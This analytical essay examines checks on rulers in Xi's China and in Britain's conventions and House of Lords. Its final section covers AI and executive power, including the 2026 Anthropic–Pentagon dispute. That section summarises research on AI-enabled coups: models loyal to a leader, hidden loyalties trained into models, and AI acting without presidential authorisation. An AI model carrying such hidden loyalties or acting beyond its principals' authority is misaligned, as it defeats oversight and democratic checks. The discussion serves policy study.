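*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) shows that a ruler can end up choosing a fight he could have avoided, because sharing power can make a rival more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling is worth 100, a fight would destroy 20 of it, and a rival without a post would have a 30 percent chance of winning. The ruler can expect 56 from a fight (70 percent of 80), and the rival can expect 24. Both would be better off with a peaceful split of 70 and 30.

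But the rival is dangerous only from time to time, and he knows the ruler will stop paying once the danger has passed. To make the payments believable, the ruler has to give him something lasting, such as command of part of the army. If that raises the rival's chance of winning to six in ten, he expects 48 from a fight and will accept no less in peace. That would leave the ruler 52, less than the 56 he expects from fighting now, so he refuses to share power. If the command raised the rival's chance only to four in ten, the rival would accept 32, and the ruler would share power because he would keep 68.

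The rival would promise not to use his new strength, and both he and the ruler would gain if the promise could be enforced. The deal fails because the ruler cannot trust this ally to keep his word, whereas accounts of dictatorship usually focus on the ruler's broken promises.

Under Hu, one Standing Committee member, Zhou Yongkang, oversaw the police and the courts. He was among the six whom Xi accused of plotting. Nobody outside the leadership can tell whether there was a plot. By Paine's argument, Xi had reason to take away Zhou's power over the police and the courts even if there was no plot.

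### Why powerful allies may not resist

Even strong allies may fail to restrain a ruler, because each may hold back, expecting another to act. All of them are safer if somebody stops the ruler, but only the person who tries will go to prison if the attempt fails.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one ally can stop a power grab by speaking up, each ally gains 10 if it is stopped, and anyone who speaks up loses 4. A lone ally would speak up. When there are *n* allies who all reason alike, each finds speaking up and staying silent equally good only if the chance that everybody else stays silent is 0.4. The chance that nobody speaks up is then 0.4 raised to the power *n* / (*n* − 1).

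| Allies able to stop the ruler | Chance that a given ally speaks | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 7 | 14% | 34% |
| 25 | 4% | 39% |

The Standing Committee now has seven members, and the Politburo usually had 25. In practice one objector would rarely be enough, which makes members even more likely to stay silent. The problem of members waiting for one another to object disappears if everyone knows whose job it is. China's elders came closest to having that job.

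Records of attempted coups in 2,515 country-years of dictatorship since 1946 offer a test. They include attempts by insiders to replace the leader while keeping the regime. The statistical model allows for the possibility that some elites attempt no coup because they are content. It predicts a better-than-even chance of at least one coup attempt by soldiers where the ruling party is weak, and almost no chance where the party is strong. Coups by party officials follow the same pattern and become rarer as the army grows stronger.

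Armies that rely on armored vehicles find coups harder because they are slow to deploy in cities. If party officials had been counting on the generals to act, they should stage more coups themselves when the generals are less able to. In the same data they do, but the increase is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the army's reliance on vehicles goes with a 12 percent rise in the likelihood of a coup by party officials.

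The results fit free-riding but do not prove it. Generals may also hold back because a strong party could defeat them, or because they fear that its leaders would side with the dictator. Kaire (2024) makes the second point more generally, arguing that conflicting interests can leave powerful elites unable to agree on when or how to challenge a leader. Madison wanted the checker's interests to conflict with those of the person he checks, but when several checkers have to act together, conflict among them helps that person.

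China had no known coup attempt in these years, so its case cannot directly confirm the argument. But when Bo Xilai openly broke the party's customs, Hu's colleagues each waited, much as the argument predicts.

### Weak allies or willing ones?

Xi met little resistance in his first years, even though his colleagues still had some means to oppose him. One explanation is that earlier leaders had filled the top of the party with people who could not mount a serious challenge.

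Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, came to this idea while collecting biographical data on the whole Chinese elite. He noticed that one group of generals, veterans of the Fourth Front Army, had survived the Cultural Revolution while thousands of others fell, according to UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak*. Their army had split from the party in the 1930s. Shih told Kuo (2022), in *China's Political 'Coalitions of the Weak'*, that Mao chose such people deliberately. After the Great Leap Forward, several senior colleagues criticized Mao openly, and he replaced well-connected veterans with men whose past could be used against them and with radical writers who had little political experience. By the early 1970s nobody could challenge him, but policymaking had largely stopped and he governed by spoken orders.

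In Shih's account, the elders of the 1980s later did something similar without a shared plan. Each preferred obedient technocrats as successors, rather than the "princelings", the ambitious and well-connected children of revolutionary leaders. The technocrats then promoted others like themselves. Xi was one of the few princelings who stayed in politics, and he worked his way up in the provinces. Other princelings had become army officers, so he had friends in the military that his technocrat rivals lacked.

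The other answer is that the elite wanted a stronger leader. In *A Strong Leader for A Time of Crisis*, Nimrod Baranovitch argues that strongman rule returned because most of the ruling elite agreed that the regime faced a severe crisis. In the inequality from the first section, Xi's colleagues had a low *p* in Shih's account and a low or negative *B* in Baranovitch's.

The two accounts make different predictions about the years before Xi could punish anyone. Hu gave up the military commission at once in 2012, whereas Jiang had held on to it for two extra years, and the outgoing leaders cut the Standing Committee from nine seats back to seven. Both steps strengthened Xi before he could force them. This supports Baranovitch's account, as does the record of corruption and drift under Hu, which Shirk also thinks helped Xi win over the elite. The party's October 2026 statement gives the same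 explanation, that Xi's leadership confronted "weak, hollow, and watered-down" party leadership. But the statement is poor evidence, because the people who adopted it had just watched many of their colleagues disappear.

Agreeing on a stronger leader in 2012 also did not mean agreeing on one with no successor and no final term. Straw polls would have shown what the Central Committee thought in 2017, but Xi replaced them with private interviews that he conducted himself. State media said that vote-buying had spoiled the polls, which may be true. Even so, a leader sure of his colleagues' support would have had little reason to give up a secret ballot that could prove it. The 2018 vote in the legislature is almost no evidence of support, because members had every reason to expect punishment for voting no.

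The choice of whom to purge could also help distinguish the accounts. A leader chosen by the elite to clean up the party would be expected to remove corrupt officials regardless of their connections. A leader following Mao's strategy would instead remove those with the widest networks and promote people with few connections. In 2022 Shih thought Xi was not following Mao's strategy, because his followers' networks were smaller than those of Hu's followers but still sizable. He added that Xi might adopt it later.

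Zhang Youxia's fall looks like such a turn. He was a princeling and a combat veteran whose father had served with Xi's father, and he had more standing in the army than any other officer. The only general left on the commission with Xi, Zhang Shengmin, made his career enforcing discipline. Two cases are little evidence, and the corruption charges may be true. A better test would be to repeat Shih's count of networks for everyone promoted since 2022, including the Central Committee that the party will elect in 2027.

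Shih also expected that a leader who picks weak subordinates would become safer but get less done, because officials with no following find it hard to make others obey them. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that key military posts remain vacant, which raises doubts about whether the army is ready for a war over Taiwan.

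## Britain: unwritten conventions where the cabinet leads Parliament

Many of Britain's most important constitutional rules, like the Chinese party's customs on succession, are not enforced by any court. They are conventions, unwritten rules that officials treat as binding, and British politicians have mostly kept them. By convention, the monarch signs every bill that Parliament passes, a prime minister who loses the confidence of the elected House of Commons resigns or calls an election, and the unelected House of Lords eventually gives way to the Commons.

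Conventions matter so much in Britain because its executive and legislative powers are fused. Voters elect only the Commons, and the party that wins a majority there normally supplies the prime minister and cabinet. In *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy*, Levy traces this arrangement to medieval kings who brought nobles and towns into government to win their cooperation. The Crown, Lords and Commons pooled their powers, and Montesquieu did not describe the result as a separation until the eighteenth century.

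The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot called the "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislature the "efficient secret" of the constitution. Gardbaum's *Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges* (2024) pairs this with the French political scientist Maurice Duverger's comparison of Parliament and government to "two machines driven by the same motor", the majority party. Because no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament and the Lords can only delay most bills, a cabinet with a firm Commons majority faces no branch of equal strength.

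### Dicey's answer

The classic explanation of why anyone obeys conventions comes from *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (first published in 1885), by the Oxford law professor Dicey. He began by admitting that politicians often break them. People tend not to notice, because when somebody gets away with breaking a rule, everyone decides that it was never a real rule.

Dicey rejected two explanations of why ministers obey conventions. Fear of impeachment cannot be why they summon Parliament every year, since only Parliament could try them and a minister who feared trial would do better not to summon it. Public opinion supports conventions, but that is not enough to explain obedience, because the public also expects people to keep their promises and merchants still default on their debts.

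His own answer was that anyone who breaks a fundamental convention will soon have to break the law. If ministers did not call Parliament for two years, which he thought no court could prevent, officers who went on enforcing army discipline would be committing crimes, because Parliament authorized it for only one year at a time. Some taxes would lapse, and ministers could not legally spend the revenue from the others. To spend it anyway, they would need help from the governors of the Bank of England and many other people who did not work for them, and a court could hold each of them personally liable.

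The Commons could do much the same to a ministry that refused to resign, by declining to renew the army law or approve spending. Dicey thought Parliament had never had to go that far because the threat was enough. In 1784 William Pitt the Younger stayed in office after repeated defeats in the Commons, and his opponents threatened to cut off his government's funding. They backed down when they saw the country was on Pitt's side.

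On this account, the law ensures that officials lose little by refusing an illegal order, so *c* in the inequality from the first section is low for hundreds of people at once. But the sanction belongs to the Commons, and it works against a cabinet that has lost its majority. If a cabinet still has a majority, its own MPs pass its army and spending bills however it behaves.

### How the Lords lost their veto

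Peers could reject a bill without breaking any law, but Dicey argued that they held back because the prime minister could ask the monarch to create enough new peers to outvote them. He said ministers rarely had to use this power, just as most people pay their debts without a creditor taking them to court.

By 1909 the Lords had long left budgets alone. That year David Lloyd George, the Liberal finance minister, proposed new taxes on land and large incomes to pay for old-age pensions and battleships. Many peers were large landowners, and most were Conservatives. The Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75. They had the legal power and the personal motive that Madison wanted a checker to have. Dicey's legal mechanism hurt the government instead of the peers who had broken the convention, because the peers had done nothing illegal, while the government lost its authority to collect some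 taxes.

The threat of new peers had not deterred the Lords, partly because only the king could create them and he was reluctant to do so before an election. The rejection forced an election in January 1910, which at first seemed to help the Lords because the Liberals lost more than a hundred seats and their majority. But the Liberals could now govern only with the support of Irish Nationalists, who wanted to abolish the Lords' veto because it stood in the way of Irish self-government.

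The Lords passed the budget that April, and the government then tried to end the Lords' veto. It held another election in December 1910, after George V had secretly promised to create the peers it needed if it won. When the promise became public the following summer, the Lords approved the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114, and most Conservative peers abstained. If they had defeated the bill, the new peers would have ended their majority as well as the veto.

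| | Money bills | Most other bills |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1911 | Lords could reject, but by convention rarely did | Lords could reject, but by convention gave way in the end |
| Parliament Act 1911 | Lords can delay for one month | Lords could delay for two years, over three sessions |
| Parliament Act 1949 | No change | Lords can delay for one year, over two sessions |

In 1914 Dicey observed that the Lords had mostly used their veto since 1832 to delay bills, and he doubted that they had ever held up for two years anything that voters really wanted. The Parliament Act 1911 therefore turned much of the old practice into law and removed the peers' freedom to make exceptions. It kept their full veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority that wanted to postpone an election would still need the Lords' consent.

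The 1949 Act shows that the two sides were far from equal by then. A Labour government wanted to nationalize the steel industry before the next election, so it used the 1911 Act to halve the time the Lords could delay a bill, without their consent.

### The Salisbury convention

Labour won a huge Commons majority in 1945 but had only 16 peers in the House of Lords, which the Conservatives dominated. Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservative peers and later became Marquess of Salisbury, reached an understanding with Viscount Addison, Labour's leader in the Lords. Under it, peers would not vote down a bill that the government had promised in its election manifesto, though they could still amend it.

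Cranborne said his reason was that voters had approved the manifesto. He also had a practical reason to act as he did, since Labour could use the 1911 Act to take more power from the Lords and had warned in its manifesto that it would not tolerate obstruction. His behavior therefore doesn't show which reason mattered more. Dicey's theory does explain why the convention could begin when the two parties were so unequal in the Lords. The Conservatives had almost all the votes there, but the Commons could reduce the power those votes carried.

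### The 2019 prorogation

Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and neither house sits until the next session begins. The monarch orders it on the prime minister's advice, and in recent decades it has usually lasted about a week or less. Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 without a reliable majority, promising to take Britain out of the European Union by October 31 with or without an agreement. In late August he advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament for five weeks, until mid-October. He said he needed the time to prepare a new program of laws, but his opponents said he wanted to stop MPs from blocking his plan.

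Dicey's mechanism could not constrain Johnson, because no essential law would lapse during a five-week suspension of Parliament. On September 3, with only days left before the suspension, 21 Conservatives voted with the opposition to take control of the Commons timetable. Johnson expelled them from the parliamentary party. Within a week, Parliament passed a law that required him to ask the EU for more time if MPs had not approved an exit agreement.

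On September 24 all 11 Supreme Court judges held that the prorogation was unlawful because it kept Parliament from doing its work and had no reasonable justification. Parliament met the next day. The judges found that the legal power to prorogue had limits and that Johnson had exceeded them, and they were careful not to present this as enforcing a convention.

In 1911 and 2019, one side broke a convention and the other responded by replacing part of it with law. Voters did not punish Johnson, and in December 2019 they gave his party a majority of 80 seats.

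### Restraint between rivals

A majority government could lawfully do far more damage than Johnson did in 2019 by passing Acts that made its opponents unlikely to win again. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) explains why parties usually hold back. Constitutions always leave some legal room to tilt elections, but each party refrains from using it because the other could do the same once in power. University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* calls this motive "fear of revenge". The law still matters because it limits how far each side could go if restraint broke down.

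A repeated game, simpler than their model and with invented numbers, shows what this requires. Each year the party in office can abuse its power, in which case it gains 4 and the other side loses 10. If both sides restrain themselves, neither gains nor loses. After one abuse, neither side restrains itself again. A payoff next year is worth 0.8 times the same payoff this year.

Let *q* be the share of future years that the party in office expects to spend out of office. If it breaches, it gains 4 now. In each later year it can expect 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is 4 − 14*q*. Adding up all the years gives

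4 + 0.8 × (4 − 14*q*) / (1 − 0.8) = 20 − 56*q*

| Share of time the party expects to be out of office | Value of a breach |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8 |
| 30% | 3.2 |
| 36% | about 0 |
| 50% | −8 |

Restraint benefits a party only if it expects to be out of office more than about 36 percent of the time. Both parties must hold back, so each has to expect to govern between about 36 and 64 percent of the time. The parties need parity over time, through alternation in office, even though the one in office may be far stronger than the opposition at any given moment.

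Since July 1945 the Conservatives have led the government for about 60 percent of the time and Labour for about 40 percent. Both shares fall within the range, but that is partly luck, because the payoffs are invented. The range is narrower if the parties are impatient. If next year's payoffs count only half as much as this year's, a party must expect to be out of office 57 percent of the time, which cannot be true of both.

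Unequal power to retaliate has the same effect. Suppose that one party's abuses do 10 units of harm to its rival, but the rival can do only 3 in return. The first party will hold back only if it expects to be out of office more than 71 percent of the time, and its rival must still expect to be out more than 36 percent of the time. These add up to more than 100 percent, so no pattern of alternation in office will keep both parties restrained.

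Helmke and colleagues think this has happened in the United States. Courts there allow states to draw electoral districts that favor one party, to require photo identification at the polls and to bar former prisoners from voting. These measures affect urban, poorer and minority voters more. As those voters moved into the Democratic Party, Republicans gained more room to tilt elections than Democrats had to respond.

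The game also assumes that a breach leaves the chance of losing office unchanged, but some breaches are meant to reduce that chance. In Hungary, where the government also comes from the parliamentary majority, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and could rewrite the constitution alone. Carolan's *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?* describes how Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed 274 of them, and had a new office fill the vacancies. The European Union won a case against Hungary for age discrimination, but the government kept most of its new judges.

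Deterrence explains some of the British cases better than others. It helps to explain why the Conservatives used their majority in the Lords to reject the budget in 1909, because that majority was permanent and no Liberal majority there would ever do the same to them. But their majority was still permanent in 1945, when they showed restraint. By then the Commons could pass laws without the Lords' consent, which is closer to Dicey's kind of threat.

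Johnson's prorogation fits better. The Conservatives had won only 9 percent of the vote in the European elections of May 2019, and many feared the party would not survive another delay to Brexit. If a breach is worth 20 instead of 4 each time, a party holds back only if it expects to be out of office at least 83 percent of the time. A later Labour government could have retaliated by proroguing Parliament for five weeks, but that would have been a mild punishment.

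### Rules that people keep without a threat

Some conventions hold even when nobody can retaliate. After the Commons voted on the invasion of Iraq in 2003, governments began to accept that MPs should debate military action before it starts. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support strikes on Syria in principle, and lost by 285 votes to 272. He immediately said he would not go ahead.

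After MPs voted against strikes on Syria in 2013, David Cameron could still legally have ordered them, and no statute would have lapsed as a result. He did not have to fear retaliation either, because a future Labour prime minister who went to war without a vote would not have harmed the Conservative Party. MPs could have tried to dismiss him, but the 30 Conservatives who voted against the strikes showed no wish to bring down their own government. Cameron most likely held back because he thought he ought to obey the vote, or because he expected to look bad if he didn't. He may also have been glad to avoid an unpopular war.

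A convention that rests on belief can also weaken quickly. In April 2018 Theresa May joined strikes on Syria without asking MPs first, and she suffered little political damage.

Canada is a clearer test because its judges described a convention without enforcing it. In 1981 Pierre Trudeau wanted to change the constitution over the objections of eight of the ten provinces. The Supreme Court said the law did not stop him, but a convention required substantial provincial consent. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 2 Outline answers to essay questions* cites the case for the principle that courts do not enforce conventions. Trudeau nevertheless went back to the provinces and got nine of them to agree.

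Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, suggests why such a public ruling might matter. Citizens resist an abuse of power only if they expect enough others to join them. When a leader does something contentious, some protest and others accept it, and each group starts to doubt that the other would defend the rules in a real crisis. So officials who want to protect democracy should often avoid acts of doubtful legitimacy, even those the rules permit.

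The prorogation divided people in this way. Many who wanted to stay in the EU saw it as an attack on Parliament, while many who wanted to leave saw a prime minister carrying out the referendum result. The judges gave everyone the same answer, though many people rejected it. But Ingham's theory is about citizens, so it explains less about why Cameron obeyed a vote that few people would have protested in the streets to defend.

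Ingham also warns against using conventions to explain too much. By convention, the Crown appoints as prime minister someone who can command a Commons majority, and following that convention is part of what makes Britain a democracy. Saying that Britain stays democratic because the Crown follows it is therefore nearly a tautology.

### When parties separate what the constitution fuses

Gardbaum (2017), in *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers*, argues that a constitution's formal rules only partly determine how concentrated power is. Parties and voting systems can fuse powers that a constitution separates, as party loyalty has done in the US Congress. Where a constitution fuses powers, a voting system that produces many parties or a split in the governing party can separate them.

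Events in Britain between 2017 and 2019 tested the second claim. Theresa May lost her majority in the 2017 election, and her party was divided over Brexit. In December 2018 the Commons held her government in contempt for refusing to publish legal advice, and ministers then released it. The next month MPs rejected her agreement with the EU by 230 votes. In September 2019 they passed a law that forced her successor, Boris Johnson, to ask the EU for a delay to Brexit.

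After Johnson won his majority that December, MPs had the same legal powers as before. They easily passed his new Brexit bill, even though it left out a clause from the October version that would have given them a say over the next round of negotiations. Since the party balance changed under the same rules, this is good evidence for Gardbaum's argument. He also notes the drawback that government before Brexit was chaotic as well as accountable.

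A British party can remove its own prime minister even when it has a large majority. In July 2022 more than 50 ministers and aides resigned within days, and Johnson had to resign although his party still had a majority of about 70. In 2026 Labour, which also had a large majority, replaced Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham mid-Parliament. Removal requires neither an impeachment nor a general election, so MPs who fear losing their seats under an unpopular leader can replace him. But that fear gives them little reason to stop an abuse that voters like.

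### The Lords in 2025 and 2026

The House of Lords has changed since Cranborne led it. Tony Blair's government removed 667 hereditary peers and let 92 stay, according to Politics.co.uk's *House of Lords Act 1999*. No party has had a majority in the Lords since then, and peers have defeated governments more often.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to remove the remaining hereditary peers. The Lords voted in July 2025 to let those already sitting stay on, the Commons refused, and the Lords gave way in 2026. Labour had also promised protection against unfair dismissal from the first day in a job, but the Lords repeatedly voted for a six-month wait, and in November 2025 ministers accepted it to get their workers' rights bill passed. Both times the peers kept to the letter of the Salisbury convention by amending the bills rather than rejecting them.

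Peers were less restrained with a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults, which the Commons had passed by 314 votes to 291 in June 2025. An individual MP had introduced it and it was not a manifesto promise, so the convention protecting manifesto bills did not apply. Macdonald (2026), in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, reports that a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments and that the bill ran out of time, which led to accusations of a filibuster. A small group could easily stop the bill because bills of this kind get little parliamentary time. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* argues that the subject deserves a better process.

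Under the Parliament Acts, the Lords could not stop the assisted dying bill again if the Commons passed the same bill in the next session. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it and urged peers "not to block" it (Morning Star, *Labour MP launches new bid to legalise assisted dying*). MPs debated it on September 11, 2026 (ABC News, *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying*, 2026). Four weeks later, *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt* (Mullock, 2026) discussed its defeat. The Commons almost certainly defeated it, because the Lords had not had time to consider it.

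Dicey would have seen a case for the Lords here, since he thought their delays sometimes protected voters from a Commons majority that did not represent them. But the public may not have been on the peers' side. PoliticsHome's *The fresh vote on assisted dying* (2026) argues that public opinion on assisted dying has stayed settled while opinion on other issues has shifted.

Most current reform proposals concern who sits in the Lords. In July 2026, a committee of peers proposed phasing in a retirement age, starting at 85 in 2029 and falling to 80. Figures in UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026) imply that 147 current members would have to leave in the first year and 353 within five years, not counting bishops. No party would lose far more than the others. But the prime minister chooses most new members, and no law limits how many. Without such a limit, a retirement age would let one prime minister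 replace much of the chamber that is supposed to check him.

*Starmer’s Lords legacy is his leadership in microcosm* (Brake 2026) called the results of Starmer's reforms "disjointed and contradictory". Burnham wants to go further and end the fully appointed House of Lords (Mortimer 2026, *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire*). Simon Opher also opposes the appointed House, and objects to "crony appointees" in *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue* (2026). Horne, a lawyer who worked for committees in both houses, defends the present members in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* (2026). He thinks they scrutinize bills better than MPs because they have more expertise and cooperate more across parties, while MPs are busy with their constituencies and under pressure from party managers.

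In a 2024 chapter, Gardbaum favors a stronger second chamber. Voters would elect both houses under different voting systems, so the governing party would rarely control both. The second house could block laws but could not dismiss the government. It would have the power, and usually the motive, to check a cabinet, while the present House of Lords has these only in part.

An elected upper house would also have less reason to give way. Dicey described a deadlock in 1878 and 1879 in the Australian colony of Victoria, which had an elected upper house. After the upper house rejected a bill, the lower house added it to the annual spending bill, and the upper house rejected that too. The government then dismissed officials and judges whom it could no longer pay. It could not appoint new members to the upper house to break the deadlock, which lasted until voters elected a lower house that could work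 with the upper one.

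## Presidents and officials with AI: a stronger executive and weaker brakes

When the deadlock in Victoria cut off the government's money, ministers had to dismiss officials and judges. A government can do very little without people to act for it, and Dicey relied on this when he argued that a British ministry could not rule illegally for long.

AI can now do some of the helpers' work. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the real limit on American presidents has always been practical, not constitutional. Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned while working in the Justice Department how hard it is for anyone to govern a bureaucracy of nearly three million people. Civil servants can delay an order, misread it on purpose or leak it. If software replaces them, a president no longer faces that resistance and also gains speed and information.

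### Why rulers need willing people

The brake is strongest when an order needs many people and any one of them can stop it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing or leaking, and that a single refusal or leak would stop the order.

| People the order needs | Chance that all of them go along |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | Under 1% |

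If AI does the work of 490 of the 500 people, the chance that the order is carried out rises from almost nothing to 90 percent. Hiring for loyalty helps a ruler less. If it cuts each person's chance of refusing to one in a thousand, all 500 will go along about 61 percent of the time.

These numbers make refusal look like a stronger check than it is, because one refusal rarely stops an order that somebody else can carry out. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor that evening. But the refusals turned the firing into a scandal that led to an impeachment inquiry.

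Refusing orders can also stop an abuse of power outright. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But Stalin had no trouble finding policemen to carry out his purges in 1937.

Five hundred officials given an illegal order make something like 500 separate decisions about whether to obey, while 500 copies of one model will mostly behave alike. Whether the order is carried out therefore depends heavily on who trained the model. Dicey's mechanism made each person who helped carry out an order personally liable, but a model has no pension or liberty to lose, so the courts could hold liable only the few people who gave the orders.

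### What a president gains

Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House, starting with emergency powers. More than 40 national emergencies are already in force, but in the past the real crises ended. He expects foreign attackers with AI to threaten power grids and banks so constantly that the emergency never ends, and each crisis to leave behind surveillance systems for use in the next.

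AI also makes it possible to enforce every law against everyone. Legislators have always set penalties knowing that officials would catch few offenders. Suppose an agency catches one violation in 50 and the fine is $1,000, so the average violation costs the offender $20. If software catches every violation, the same law becomes 50 times as harsh without a new vote in Congress. Congress could lower the fine, but the president could veto the change.

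Rozenshtein's third concern is propaganda. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not restrict what the government itself says, and AI would let a president send a different message to every voter at almost no cost.

The fourth is military secrecy. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in national security a "double black box" because nobody can fully explain how the system reached its decision, and classification hides it from outsiders. Rozenshtein imagines an American system that detects a probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables a foreign military network within three minutes. The president learns of this at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it at the same time as CNN.

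His last mechanism is control of the government's staff. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo in every agency against what the president would probably want. Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 subjects. With this model, a president would in effect also have a view on subjects such as wetlands permits and organic labels.

The last two ideas are hard to reconcile. In one, the president controls everything, and in the other, an AI system starts a military operation without her. Congress loses power in both cases, but the remedies differ. If AI always obeys, the danger is the person it obeys, and the checks have to constrain that person. If it acts on its own, a president who wants to obey the law might be unable to.

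Officials who delay an illegal order protect the public, but they can also delay a lawful policy that voters chose. Truman joked that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein accepts that AI could make government faster and less biased, but still wants officials to keep some leeway.

### A coup, or a slow loss of leverage

Rozenshtein writes about presidents who stay more or less within the law as courts now read it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a small group that takes power illegally. Such groups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the paper describes three ways AI could let them do without that cooperation. A head of state could deploy AI that is loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into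 a model that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

The first removes the refusals. The second is harder to guard against, because nobody knows there is anything to resist. The third, a loss of parity, depends on how fast AI improves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if progress is gradual, rival countries can keep up and none gains a decisive advantage. It predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would give whoever controls it domestic power that democratic checks probably could not survive. But the paper takes its assumption of a sudden military lead from the people it criticizes and does not defend it.

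*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that citizens could lose influence over the state without a coup or a sudden lead in AI. States have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI supplies the revenue and does the work, governments can give less weight to what people want, even if elections continue. Companies and agencies would hand work to AI for ordinary competitive reasons, and nobody would have to plan the result. Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for public jobs and citizens stay out of politics, is only a rough precedent because the state still needs people to staff its army and police.

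Some of this has already happened, but the steps that would matter most have not.

| Step | What has happened | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of many staff | By Rozenshtein's account, 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system that analyzes video, do what once took 2,000 | Similar savings across ordinary agencies |
| AI watches officials | The cost-cutting office DOGE used a model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email in 2025 | Routine screening of all messages for loyalty |
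| AI stands in for the president | No known case | A model of his views that reviews every decision |
| AI replaces soldiers and police | An AI-flown F-16 has fought human pilots in mock dogfights | A force that obeys orders soldiers would refuse |
| The state stops needing citizens | No known case | Most public revenue comes from AI |

Rozenshtein says that today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for all five of his mechanisms. That is plausible as a claim about the technology, but he offers more scenarios than evidence for agencies adopting the tools and officials obeying them. The email case is his best evidence. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their jobs were essential. A system that can do that could also look for dissent. The model was Meta's Llama 2, which anyone can download and run, so Meta could not withdraw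 it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 another AI company tried to limit what the executive could do with its product. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for them were fairly loose, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that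 existing law does not address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns understandable, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. If the company refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry. Amodei refused on February 26.

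The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth signed a formal designation on March 3. The law he cited dates from 2010, when Congress worried that adversaries would sabotage military computer systems through their suppliers.

Civil servants did very little to slow this down. The government's purchasing and personnel agencies cut off Claude the same day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week. An order to switch off a tool is easy to obey, so this is a weak test of the brake Rozenshtein describes. But it illustrates that a president can often get quick obedience without AI.

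The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Lin found that the company could do neither. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see the military's prompts, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

By August the government had backed away from the claim of a hidden way in. It now argued mainly that Anthropic had lost its trust by criticizing the department in the press. Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the 2010 law. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

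Hegseth had also relied on a 2018 law on federal purchasing, and challenges under that law go to the appeals court in Washington. In April a three-judge panel there refused to suspend the designation, which is consistent with Posner and Vermeule's view that courts defer to the executive in emergencies. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war.

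On September 25 the panel upheld the designation 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Neomi Rao, like Katsas a Trump appointee, joined him. Karen Henderson, appointed by an earlier Republican president, dissented.

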